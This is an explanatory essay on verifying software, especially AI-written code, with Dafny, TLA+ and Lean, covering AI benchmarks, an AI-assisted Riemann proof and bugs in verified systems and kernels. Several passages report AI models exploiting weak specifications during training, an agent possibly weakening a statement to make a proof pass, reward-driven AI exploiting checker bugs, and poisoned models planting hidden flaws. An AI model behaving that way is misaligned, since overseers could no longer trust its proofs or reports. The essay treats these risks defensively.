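Haiku's specification did nothing, so no thread ever acquired the lock and two threads could never hold it at once. It matched only the 6 windows in which the real lock didn't change either. It passed for the same reason that an empty `transfer` function satisfied the bank's first property. Readers of a "no violations found" result therefore need to know how many distinct states the search reached. That number would not have exposed the error in Fable's specification, which did not release the lock in any of the 11 windows that required it. Only comparison with the real logs revealed this.

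Much of the trouble came from the format. Dubray had asked for a specification in SAM, a programming pattern he invented that has several interacting parts. When he instead asked for a plain function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, all four AI models matched all 28 windows on every attempt. They did equally well in TLA+ when the prompt spelled out the rules of the lock, so their greater familiarity with JavaScript made no visible difference. The result is more credible because it counts against his own invention, but he ran only five attempts per condition on a very small system.

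The simple format was not enough for Etcd's Raft, where none of the 20 specifications passed every check. Most of the mismatches with the logs concerned the rule for when a machine votes for a candidate. Fable matched all 97 windows in four of its five attempts, but those specifications violated the invariant that a machine never marks more entries as final than its list contains. Fable had left out the safeguard against this and added a comment that a leader never asks for it. That is true of a correct leader, but the search also tried messages that a correct leader would not send. Checking against the logs could not have exposed this error because no real run contained such a message, and the search alone would have missed the voting errors.

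These scores are not comparable with the 15.38% from 2025, because Dubray prescribed the variables and counted windows instead of actions. The newer models still seem to get much closer to the code, but they are less reliable at correcting themselves. After one round of detailed feedback on Etcd, two of Opus's five specifications passed everything. Three of Sonnet's became much worse, and one of those fell from 95 matched windows to 47.

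### From search to proof

Even when a model is faithful, searching its states doesn't establish that the design works with more machines than the search included. Proving that it does has often meant describing the design again in another tool, and the two descriptions may differ. With Veil, a tool by Pîrlea and colleagues, engineers can use one description for both the search and the proof inside the proof assistant Lean. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of how researchers verify consensus protocols, explains that Veil can search a design up to a limit, much like a model checker, and can also generate the logical conditions that a general proof requires. For a lock, a typical condition is that if at most one thread holds it before a step, at most one holds it afterwards, however many threads there are. An automatic solver tries to prove each condition, and the engineer uses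 Lean to prove any that the solver can't.

Pîrlea and colleagues tried Veil on Paxos, an older protocol related to Raft, and on the Stellar payment network's protocol, for which earlier researchers had needed two separate tools. As of March 2026, Veil could help prove that a protocol never accepts two conflicting transactions, but it had no built-in support for liveness properties, such as the claim that a protocol eventually accepts a transaction.

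## Evidence from machine-checked proof

Veil's proofs are about a protocol's design. Engineers can also prove properties of the code itself, and such a proof covers every input, including those that random tests would almost never generate.

### From code to logical conditions

The verifier for Dafny, the language in which Lahiri studied specifications, checks `transfer` without running it. It combines the code and its specification into a logical formula, called a *verification condition*, and tries to prove it. If the formula is true, the code meets the specification. Here is `transfer` in Dafny, with the accounts as positions in an array. The specification is the bank's early demand about the total of the two balances, and it doesn't require a and b to be different accounts.

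```
method Transfer(bal: array<int>, a: int, b: int, n: int)
  requires 0 <= a < bal.Length && 0 <= b < bal.Length
  requires n >= 0
  modifies bal
  ensures bal[a] + bal[b] == old(bal[a] + bal[b])
{
  var x := bal[a];
  var y := bal[b];
  if n > x { return; }
  bal[a] := x - n;
  bal[b] := y + n;
}
```

The `requires` lines are the precondition, the `ensures` line is the postcondition, and `old` marks a value from before the call. If the function refuses the transfer, nothing changes and the postcondition is obviously true. For the other branch, the verifier uses Hoare's rule for assignments: whatever must be true after an assignment must already be true before it, with the new value substituted in. After the two writes, `bal[b]` is y + n. If a and b differ, `bal[a]` is x − n. If they are the same account, the second write has replaced the first, and y is equal to x. The condition therefore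 has two cases:

```
a ≠ b:   (x - n) + (y + n) = x + y     true for all values
a = b:   (x + n) + (x + n) = x + x     true only if n = 0
```

Dafny passes such conditions to an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values that would make a formula false. If the solver shows that none exist, the condition is proved. Here a balance of 100 and n = 30 make the second case false, so Dafny rejects the function. The random test with 1,000 accounts missed this bug nine times out of ten, but the solver doesn't depend on which accounts are sampled.

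The bank can change the precondition or the code. If it adds `requires a != b`, only the first case remains and the proof succeeds. Dafny then tries to prove at every call that the two accounts differ, so nobody has to search the program for calls that break the rule. Alternatively, the bank can change the last line to `bal[b] := bal[b] + n`, which reads the balance after the first write. A transfer of 30 from an account to itself then takes its balance from 100 to 70 and back to 100. This change isn't enough for the stronger postcondition, in which a falls by n and b rises by n, because the same transfer would have to leave the account with both 70 and 130. The bank must then keep the precondition or treat such transfers as a separate case.

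If the code contains a loop, the programmer also supplies an invariant, and the verifier generates a condition for each stage. For Hoare's division program, with the invariant x = r + y × q, they are:

```
Start:     x = x + y × 0
One pass:  if x = r + y × q and y ≤ r,
           then x = (r - y) + y × (q + 1)
End:       if x = r + y × q and r < y, the postcondition holds
```

Solvers sometimes fail to prove true conditions, especially those that multiply variables, so a failed proof does not by itself show that the code is wrong. When a solver fails on a true condition, the programmer adds intermediate statements to guide it.

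Verus does the same job for Rust. In a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, the author writes the proof, mostly as a series of *tactics*, which are commands that split a goal into simpler ones or try to finish it automatically. In Lean, the first case above looks like this:

```
theorem total_kept (x y n : Int) :
    (x - n) + (y + n) = x + y := by omega
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, and `omega` is a tactic for whole-number arithmetic. According to Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), solvers make proofs faster to write but limit what they can express, while proof assistants allow a wider range of reasoning but take longer.

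### Checking a proof without trusting its author

A tactic like `omega` is a complicated program and may contain bugs. Lean therefore makes it produce a full proof, which a separate program called the *kernel* checks step by step. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* gives the size of such a kernel as a few thousand lines. A correct kernel rejects a faulty proof, whether it comes from a tactic, a student or an AI system. Users of Dafny have to trust more software, including the solver and the program that generates the verification conditions.

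The largest demonstration so far comes from mathematics. The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points, called zeros, where the zeta function equals zero. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read in full, but *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, notes that two of its 175,187 files contain the whole claim. The central statement is that every zero has real part 1/2, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

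The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. The communities followed a set of questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was Mathlib's statement and not just a similar one, and several kernels accepted the proof.

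Compiling a Lean project runs its author's code, which could in principle tamper with the checker or delete files. The final checks therefore used an *export*, a file that contains the proof but no program to run. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the export's size as 62 gigabytes. A kernel written in Rust accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran these checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose AI had helped write the proof. This connection matters little because he published the files with their digital fingerprints, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the run.

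Independent kernels mattered here because Alpöge's code compiled with Lean 4.33.1, which had a bug that let it mark a bogus proof as checked, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had shown in September. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another written in a different language. Con-leche also comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent.

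Within about a week, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to write a much shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long, which also passed several kernels. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that no mathematician had read even this version all the way through. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, was still undecided in early December, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains. A kernel can settle whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true, which requires somebody to understand the argument.

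A reader who trusts the kernels needs to read only the statement, but statements can be long. Xena gives the example of another recent AI-made proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. People also call the wrong claim "checked". Of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw the two together could easily assume so.

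Software specifications are usually less settled than the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathematicians agreed on that statement long ago, but a bank's specification is often as new as the code and may still be changing.

### De Moura's case for proving AI-written code

De Moura wants AI systems to prove that the software they write is correct, and an independent checker to judge the proofs. He says in his essay that the company selling the AI should not also control the verifier, because that would be a conflict of interest. He wants the verifier to be open source and not controlled by any single vendor.

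De Moura is also concerned about sabotage. An attacker who could poison an AI system's training data might plant subtle flaws in everything it writes, and could study a project's tests to make sure the flaws pass them. One of his examples is a library for encrypted connections, whose running time must not depend on the secret key. An AI system rewrites the library and introduces a branch that depends on a few bits of the key. The answers are still correct, so ordinary tests pass, but someone who measures the timing can learn about the key. De Moura says a proof of constant running time would catch this instantly, which is true provided that somebody has stated that property and the prover's description of the machine includes timing. A proof that the library encrypts and decrypts correctly would succeed despite the leak.

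He also argues that proof has been too expensive for most software, but that AI could lower the cost and save companies time overall, since they now spend months testing products and getting them certified. He suggests using the slow reference models described earlier as specifications. The user and the AI write a simple program together, and the AI then writes a fast one and proves that the two are equivalent.

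The most disputed claim in de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* is that if each component has a proof against a shared specification, the combination is "guaranteed correct by construction". A commenter in the essay's Lobsters thread replied that combining verified components is among the most common ways for verified code to fail in production. Two components can each satisfy their own proved properties and together violate a property of the whole system.

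Suppose the bank limits each customer to 10,000 dollars of transfers a day. One team proves that the mobile app never sends more than that for a customer, and another team proves the same about the branch software. Both proofs are correct, but a customer can still transfer 20,000 dollars in a day by sending 10,000 through each. The Dafny proof of `transfer` has a similar gap because it assumes that nothing else changes the balances while the function runs. Two simultaneous transfers can therefore still create money, as they did in the TLA+ model.

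Another participant wondered whether de Moura meant a global specification that every component refers to. On that reading he is largely right. If the shared specification applies the limit to the sum of all channels, the app's team has to prove something about a total that the branch can also change. They can't do so until the two programs share a counter, so they find the problem before release. The components therefore combine safely only if somebody states the property of the whole and proves that it follows from the properties of the parts, which is extra work beyond proving the parts.

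### What proof cost by hand

The standard example of a large-scale proof written by hand is the proof of seL4, an operating system kernel (the system's core program). In 2009, its developers announced a proof that its 8,700 lines of C do what its specification requires. Designing and writing the program had taken about 2 person-years. The proof was some 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, 9 of which went into reusable tools and libraries. The developers estimated that proving a second program of this kind would take about 6 person-years.

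De Moura's recollection of his years at Microsoft is consistent with this. He told Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*) that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as building it, so proof was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography.

Writing the statement also takes work. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, mathematicians checked a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze in Lean. Tan reports that a team of experts needed a month to translate the statement of the key intermediate theorem. They then verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). An AI system that writes proofs could remove most of the work of proving, but people would still have to make sure that the statement is right.

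### The vericoding benchmark

*Vericoding* means having an AI system write code and a machine-checked proof that the code meets a given specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues coined the term in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) as a contrast to "vibe coding", where a user describes a program in ordinary language and accepts whatever the AI produces. Their collection contains 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. Many came from existing sets of programming exercises or the documentation of mathematical libraries, and language models translated specifications from one language to another. After automatic quality checks, 10,868 were left for the experiments.

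The AI model receives a file with a specification and gaps where the code and proof should be, normally without a description in words. After the model fills the gaps, a script looks for known tricks, such as `assume(false)`, which makes everything after it provable, and `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a missing proof. The researchers also prevented models from replacing a postcondition with one that is always true. The verifier then checks the file. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five times in most cases. It may change the code to make the proof easier.

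Each language had between 2,100 and 2,400 tasks in the main comparison:

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

A company that uses one AI model should expect results closer to the last column than to the middle one, which people usually quote. The models wrote the code easily and had more trouble with the proofs. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus was harder than Dafny partly because Rust's integers have a maximum size, so the proof must rule out overflow. For Lean, they point out that the models had trained mainly on proofs in mathematics, and that a person sees the state of the proof after every step, while the models received it only five times per task. The gap between languages therefore results partly from the experiment's design.

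Adding a description in words did not help on the set where the researchers tried it. This is not very surprising, because the verifier checks only the formal specification, and a model can pass without identifying the function's purpose.

Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications that trivial programs could satisfy, either because a translation had lost something or because the human author had left something out. They also read five successful solutions for each language and source. About 9% of those tasks had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. The solutions counted as successes because they met the specifications the models were given, just as the empty `transfer` would under the bank's first specification. The success rates therefore overstate how often a model solved the intended problem.

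The study also tested models on an easier task, adding a proof to existing code. On a set of 782 Dafny programs, the best model in June 2024 succeeded on 68%, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 89% about a year later. The abstract reports a rise from 68% to 96%, which compares a single model with several models combined.

### From exercises to larger proofs

The models in that table date from 2025. Later research has concentrated on training models and guiding their searches. Tan trained open models on Dafny tasks, rewarding them when the verifier accepted their work. Their success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but much of the gain came from exploiting weak specifications. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models respond to error messages, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, a smaller but much more believable gain. The work also shows that a weak specification does more harm in training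 than in a benchmark, because the model learns to exploit the weakness.

Tan's other experiments left the model unchanged and improved the search. His program split a Lean proof into smaller goals, worked on each one and repaired failures. On a pilot set from the vericoding benchmark, success rose from 46.2% to 69.2%. These percentages would fit 6 and 9 tasks out of 13, so the pilot set may have been very small. On a second collection, the method solved 7 of 42 tasks it had previously failed to solve.

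Almost all of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. To try something closer to real software, Tan built Dalek-Bench from a project to verify curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses. He describes the preliminary results as weak. Proving something about one function in a large library is difficult because the proof depends on definitions and earlier results scattered through many files.

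Mathematics has moved much faster. Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Superinteressante reports that the AI took 11 days, while the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had planned five years. The Riemann proof followed after about six weeks of work. These projects had far more computing time than the five attempts in the vericoding benchmark, so Lean itself was evidently not the obstacle for the models. They also began with fixed statements and a library of more than 200,000 proved theorems. Tan notes that the stock of verified software is orders of magnitude smaller, and that developers have to work out the specification alongside the program.

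Some results for software are encouraging. Claude proved that its Lean translation of zlib restores any compressed file under a gigabyte. De Moura also reports that, for simpler protocols in Veil, Claude Code can find most of the invariants a proof needs within minutes. Finding them has traditionally been one of the slowest parts of such work. Neither case involves a large program that many people keep changing, which is what most companies have.

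### When the code or the prover changes

A verified program needs a valid proof after every change. Suppose the bank starts taking a 1 dollar fee from a on each transfer and paying it into its own account. Each transfer now reduces the combined balance of a and b by 1 dollar, so Dafny rejects the new code. The code is right, but the specification is out of date. The engineer has to include the bank's account in the total before the proof can succeed.

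The same change could also introduce a real bug. If the programmer leaves the test as `n > x`, a customer with 100 can transfer 100, pay the fee and end at −1. If the specification forbids negative balances, the verifier rejects this version too. Both rejections look much the same on screen, and someone has to decide whether to change the code or the specification.

In other cases neither is wrong. De Moura complains that proofs that depend on solvers often break when the solver is updated, or when a developer rewrites a specification in an equivalent form. A solver uses rules of thumb to choose which facts to try, and a small change can make it run out of time. He presents this as an argument for Lean, where the author controls the search. Version changes can cause problems with Lean too. During the Riemann checks, older copies of two checkers could not handle one of the definitions, and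 a third could not read files from an earlier version of Lean. When Sutherland used a copy of this third checker built for the earlier version, five files exceeded its default step limit, but they passed once he raised the limit. In all of these failures the check did not finish, so none was evidence against the proof.

Maintaining a proof can take a lot of work even when the prover is stable. The seL4 developers added a feature that changed less than 5% of the code but affected many parts of the system, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. Maintenance is probably a bigger obstacle for ordinary companies than the first proof, because they change their code every day.

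AI systems are unusually well suited to repairing proofs, because nobody has to review a repair, however ugly, as long as the statement stays the same and the kernel accepts the result. The shortening of the Riemann proof shows how extensive such rewriting can be. Volunteers first tried to delete unused parts automatically, but they removed only about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled. Sernau and Claude expanded the definitions into one long proof, simplified it across the boundaries between files and packed it up again, replacing some arguments with new ones. According to ITHome, the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, while the compact version takes one to two hours on a machine with 12 cores. A proof that is quick to check is also easier to maintain, because the agent finds out sooner whether a repair has worked.

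The statement has to stay fixed, though, and an agent told to make a failing proof pass may find it easier to change the statement than the proof. In the fee example, it could delete the postcondition about the total, and Dafny would accept the result. The bank can let an agent edit proofs freely but require a person to approve every change to a `requires` or `ensures` line, which for `transfer` means reading about four lines. Its build can also reject any file that contains `assume` or `sorry`.

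## What testing has found in verified software

Suppose Dafny has accepted `transfer` and nobody has changed the specification since. The proof holds for the running program that customers depend on only if many other things work, which together are called the *trusted base*. For `transfer`, the trusted base contains the specification, Dafny and its solver, the compiler that turns the function into machine instructions, the database, the operating system and the processor. A fault in any of them can lose a customer's money while the proof remains valid.

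Researchers have looked for such faults by trying to break software that came with a machine-checked proof. They tested a compiler first, then three distributed systems, and in 2026 a library that AI had written and verified.

### A verified compiler

A faulty compiler can turn a correct `transfer` into incorrect machine code without warning. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports on three years of testing 11 C compilers. One was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program.

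The team's tool, Csmith, writes a random C program that does some calculations and prints a checksum of its variables. As in the test suggested earlier for Anthropic's compiler, the researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one checksum differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. But the C standard leaves 191 kinds of operation undefined, such as dividing by zero, and allows several behaviours in another 52 cases. Two correct compilers may produce different checksums for a program that depends on any of these, and much of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code is therefore devoted to avoiding them.

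The researchers reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. Every compiler they tested crashed on at least one valid program and silently produced wrong code for another.

CompCert was no exception at first. It mistranslated this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
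}
```

In C, `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, and −1 is smaller than both, so the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0, which would be correct if the program treated −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, the part that reads the C text, which the proof did not cover. Two more came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. The description let one kind of instruction contain a number of any size, but the real instruction has only 16 bits for it. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the oversized numbers, so no wrong program resulted. Testing also found a handful of crashes.

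The proved part of CompCert did much better. All the other compilers had bugs in the middle stages, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster. Csmith found no wrong-code errors in a development version of CompCert from early 2011 after six years of processor time, although it had needed only a few hours to find errors in each commercial compiler. CompCert optimises less aggressively than GCC or LLVM, so it has fewer places to go wrong, but that hardly explains why Csmith found none. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to some of the front end, partly because of bugs reported there.

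### Three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. IronFleet has a Dafny proof of a server library based on Paxos. Verdi has a proof of Raft in Coq, as Rocq was then called. Chapar, also proved in Coq, is a data store meant to provide *causal consistency*, so that a client who sees an effect can also see its cause. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code, fuzzing the network and the disk, and checking whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs.

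Eleven of the bugs were in the *shim layer*, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim, for example, treated each read from a network connection as a complete request, so the server crashed when a read returned only part of one. When Verdi saved a new snapshot of its data, it removed the old one before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at that moment lost data. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its shim used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old message arrived twice, the server applied it again and could overwrite a newer value. Nine of the eleven bugs made servers crash or hang.

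One of the eleven bugs occurred while proved code was running. When a Verdi server has been offline, the leader lists the entries that server missed, using a function that calls itself once for each entry. The proof did not cover memory use. If the server had missed more than 500,000 entries, the leader ran out of memory for nested calls and crashed.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to execute each request exactly once. The code filtered out duplicates, but when the researchers disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the server still passed verification. The bank's specification has the same gap. If the network delivers a customer's request twice, `transfer` runs twice, each run satisfies the postcondition, and the customer has paid 60 instead of 30. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider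 it a bug, because they understood their guarantee, *linearizability*, not to require exactly-once execution. The other bug was in one of Chapar's example programs, where an assertion repeated the condition of the branch it was in and so could never fail.

The last three bugs were in the verification tools, but outside the parts that check proofs. In the first, IronFleet's build program read only the first message in Dafny's report and missed a second one about the solver crashing, so after a crash it reported success for any program, even one that asserted something false. In the second, the solver crashed because IronFleet's developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. In the third, when a user interrupted Dafny, it reported that it had found no errors.

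The researchers looked specifically for errors in the systems' protocol implementations and found none. They also sampled 555 bug reports from one year of four widely used unverified systems. Twelve of the reports concerned the protocol, with at least one in each system. Because protocols are notoriously hard to implement, this is good evidence that the proofs prevented errors in the parts they covered. Total bug counts can't be fairly compared, because the unverified systems had far more features and users.

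These results don't show that proof was the best use of the effort either. In a mailing-list post titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques, and asks which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. That would be a better experiment, but an expensive one.

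Fonseca and colleagues explain the pattern by redundancy. A bug in a proved component survives only if the developer makes a mistake in the code and another mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it, whereas in the shim one mistake is enough. The specification, shim and auxiliary tools typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted base, so testing them takes little effort. The researchers built a toolkit that concentrates on these parts and detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

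### A compression library written and proved by AI

The Lean translation of zlib described earlier is called lean-zip. Kim Morrison ran the experiment at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. According to *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, Claude had little human guidance and no special training or tools for proving theorems. A faster version, with a proof that it matches the first one, was still in progress.

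The main theorem about lean-zip is that compressing any data under a gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it restores the original data. The gigabyte limit comes from the proof, not the format. Claude needed a bound on the number of steps and chose one large enough to finish the proof.

In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan asked a Claude agent to find vulnerabilities in the lean-zip library, as he describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He first removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the original C library, because he worried that the agent would give up early if it knew the code was verified. Gopinathan says that ten agents built lean-zip, but de Moura's essay mentions only one. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, de Moura (2026) says that ten agents built a different project, a small verified programming language.

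Claude ran 16 fuzzers on six parts of the library for about 19 hours. It also wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib, and used tools that detect memory misuse. After 105,823,818 executions, it had found four inputs that caused crashes, and these revealed two bugs.

The first was in lean-zip's parser for ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the parser requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes therefore made the program run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use this for a *denial of service*, which stops a program from serving anyone else.

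The second was a buffer overflow in the Lean *runtime*, the C++ support code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requested an extremely large array, the runtime set aside far too little memory, and the program then wrote past the end of it. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that month. When Gopinathan updated his post, a fix was awaiting approval.

The fuzzers found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code. Gopinathan calls this the remarkable result, but it may be due more to the language than to the proofs. Lean normally prevents a program from reading or writing outside an array, even if nothing has been proved about the program. The unproved archive parser had no memory faults of its own either. The fuzzers also hardly tested the main theorem, which concerns files that lean-zip itself compressed, because most of the attacks used damaged or hostile files.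 Fuzzers look for crashes, so they would not normally detect a file that came back with the wrong contents. The experiment shows that lean-zip is hard to attack through memory errors, but it adds little evidence for the theorem, which still rests on its proof.

### Outside the proof

These faults fall into three classes. The table leaves out CompCert's crashes, whose location Yang and colleagues don't report.

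| Kind of fault | CompCert | IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | lean-zip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A property that nobody stated | 6 (front end) | 2 (specifications) | 1 (archive parser) |
| A false assumption about the surroundings | 2 (processor description) | 11 (shim layer) | 0 |
| A fault in the checker or runtime | 0 | 3 (verification tools) | 1 (Lean runtime) |

The first two rows overlap somewhat. For example, someone could say that CompCert's proof falsely assumed a correct front end. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. If nobody stated a property, somebody has to think of it, and rerunning the verifier will not help. But the proof already makes assumptions about the software's surroundings, at least implicitly, so an engineer can list and test them.

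`transfer` has a false assumption of this kind waiting for it. Dafny's type `int` has no largest value, so the proof treats y + n as an ordinary sum. Now suppose a programmer translates the function into a language where each balance is an unsigned 64-bit integer, which can hold any whole number from 0 to 2<sup>64</sup> − 1. If a result is too large, the machine typically subtracts 2<sup>64</sup> and carries on. When b holds 2<sup>64</sup> − 10 and receives 30, the new balance is:

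```
(2^64 - 10) + 30 = 2^64 + 20, which is stored as 20
```

Account a has paid 30, and almost all of b's balance has disappeared. The proof is still correct, but it applies to numbers that the machine doesn't use. The tests in the earlier section would not find the bug either, because their balances never exceeded 1,000.

A bank that counts in cents would reach this limit only if an account held more than 184 quadrillion dollars. But the digital currency ether divides each coin into 10<sup>18</sup> units, so a balance of 19 coins would not fit. The bank can avoid the problem by proving the function for a bounded type. The verifier then requires evidence that y + n stays within range. A run-time check must be written as n ≤ (2<sup>64</sup> − 1) − y. The more obvious check, y + n ≤ 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, always succeeds because the sum wraps round before the comparison.

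The bug in Lean's runtime was the same mistake. The runtime calculates how much memory an array needs by adding 24 bytes to the size of the array's contents. If the contents are 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes, the sum wraps round to 23.

### Faults in the checkers

Everything so far assumes the proofs were valid. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two faults in the kernel within a week, either of which could make it accept a false theorem. People working with an AI system had also found bugs in Rocq early that year.

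Patrick Hulin found the first Lean fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) fixes it by adding a missing check to the kernel. An attacker could exploit the fault only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, where such code already had simpler ways to cheat. The fault didn't affect people who used comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from authors who may be dishonest.

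The second fault did affect them. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Kumar's file did not settle the conjecture, which remains open. The kernel accepted the file because it skipped a type check when handling *nested inductive types*, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees.

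Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the faulty kernel could have accepted a proof that the original `transfer` never creates money. The developers' postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, says they pushed a fix an hour later. The fix added the missing check, and Lean FRO released it the same day in *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The developers further tightened the kernel's rules for such types in August, according to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026).

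The usual defence is a second, independent kernel, as in the Riemann checks. Csmith's results offer some support for this, since Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test program. Lean's main independent checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It performed the check that Lean's kernel had skipped, but a week-old version still accepted the false disproof because of an unrelated bug. Its developers had fixed that bug about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

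Independent checkers protect much better against accidental errors than against someone trying to get a false proof accepted. Suppose each of two checkers misses one accidental error in 1,000. If their bugs are unrelated, both will miss the same error only once in a million. But an attacker can search for one bug in each checker and write a proof that uses both, so adding the second checker roughly doubles the attacker's work instead of multiplying it by 1,000. An AI system whose reward depends on getting a proof accepted is closer to the attacker than to someone who makes accidental errors.

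The checkers also have to be independent in practice. A third one, described in *Lean4Lean* (2024), was vulnerable to the Collatz bug because its treatment of inductive types was a port of the official code. Its developers' attempt to prove parts of the kernel correct also exposed an earlier soundness bug. After the July episode, the Lean FRO promised to invest in more independent kernels. Lean FRO's *Checker “kiota”* lists a newer one, which its developer wrote from scratch.

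Other parts of Lean can also make a false theorem look proved. The bogus September 2026 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on a fault in the function that extracts part of a string. Trail of Bits, which found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code, stresses that the kernel's logic was sound. Lean's developers fixed the function in version 4.34.0-rc1.

### An old argument about proofs and machines

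The idea that a proof can't make a program trustworthy is much older than these studies. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, look for holes and use the result in their own work, not just because somebody has written a proof. They thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to do this, so such proofs couldn't earn the same confidence.

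Dijkstra, who saw an earlier version, called it "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". A more useful reply is that a proof assistant's kernel can check the steps that nobody wants to read. The evidence since then supports this reply. CompCert's optimiser and the three distributed protocols held up well under testing, although their proofs had received far less public scrutiny than a famous theorem's. A 2019 post on Lipton's own blog, *a clever way to find compiler bugs*, reproduces the passage in which Yang and colleagues say they could not break CompCert.

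The argument is stronger for specifications. Fonseca's team and IronFleet's developers agreed about what the code did and what the proof covered, but disagreed about what "linearizability" guarantees users. No kernel could settle that question, so they discussed it, and the developers added a comment to the source code explaining what the specification leaves out.

James Fetzer, a philosopher, made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). We can prove things about an algorithm, as we can about numbers, because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process. A proof can establish that an ideal machine would leave 70 and 80 in the two accounts. Whether a particular machine does so depends on its circuits, and only observation can provide evidence about those. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform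 on a real machine.

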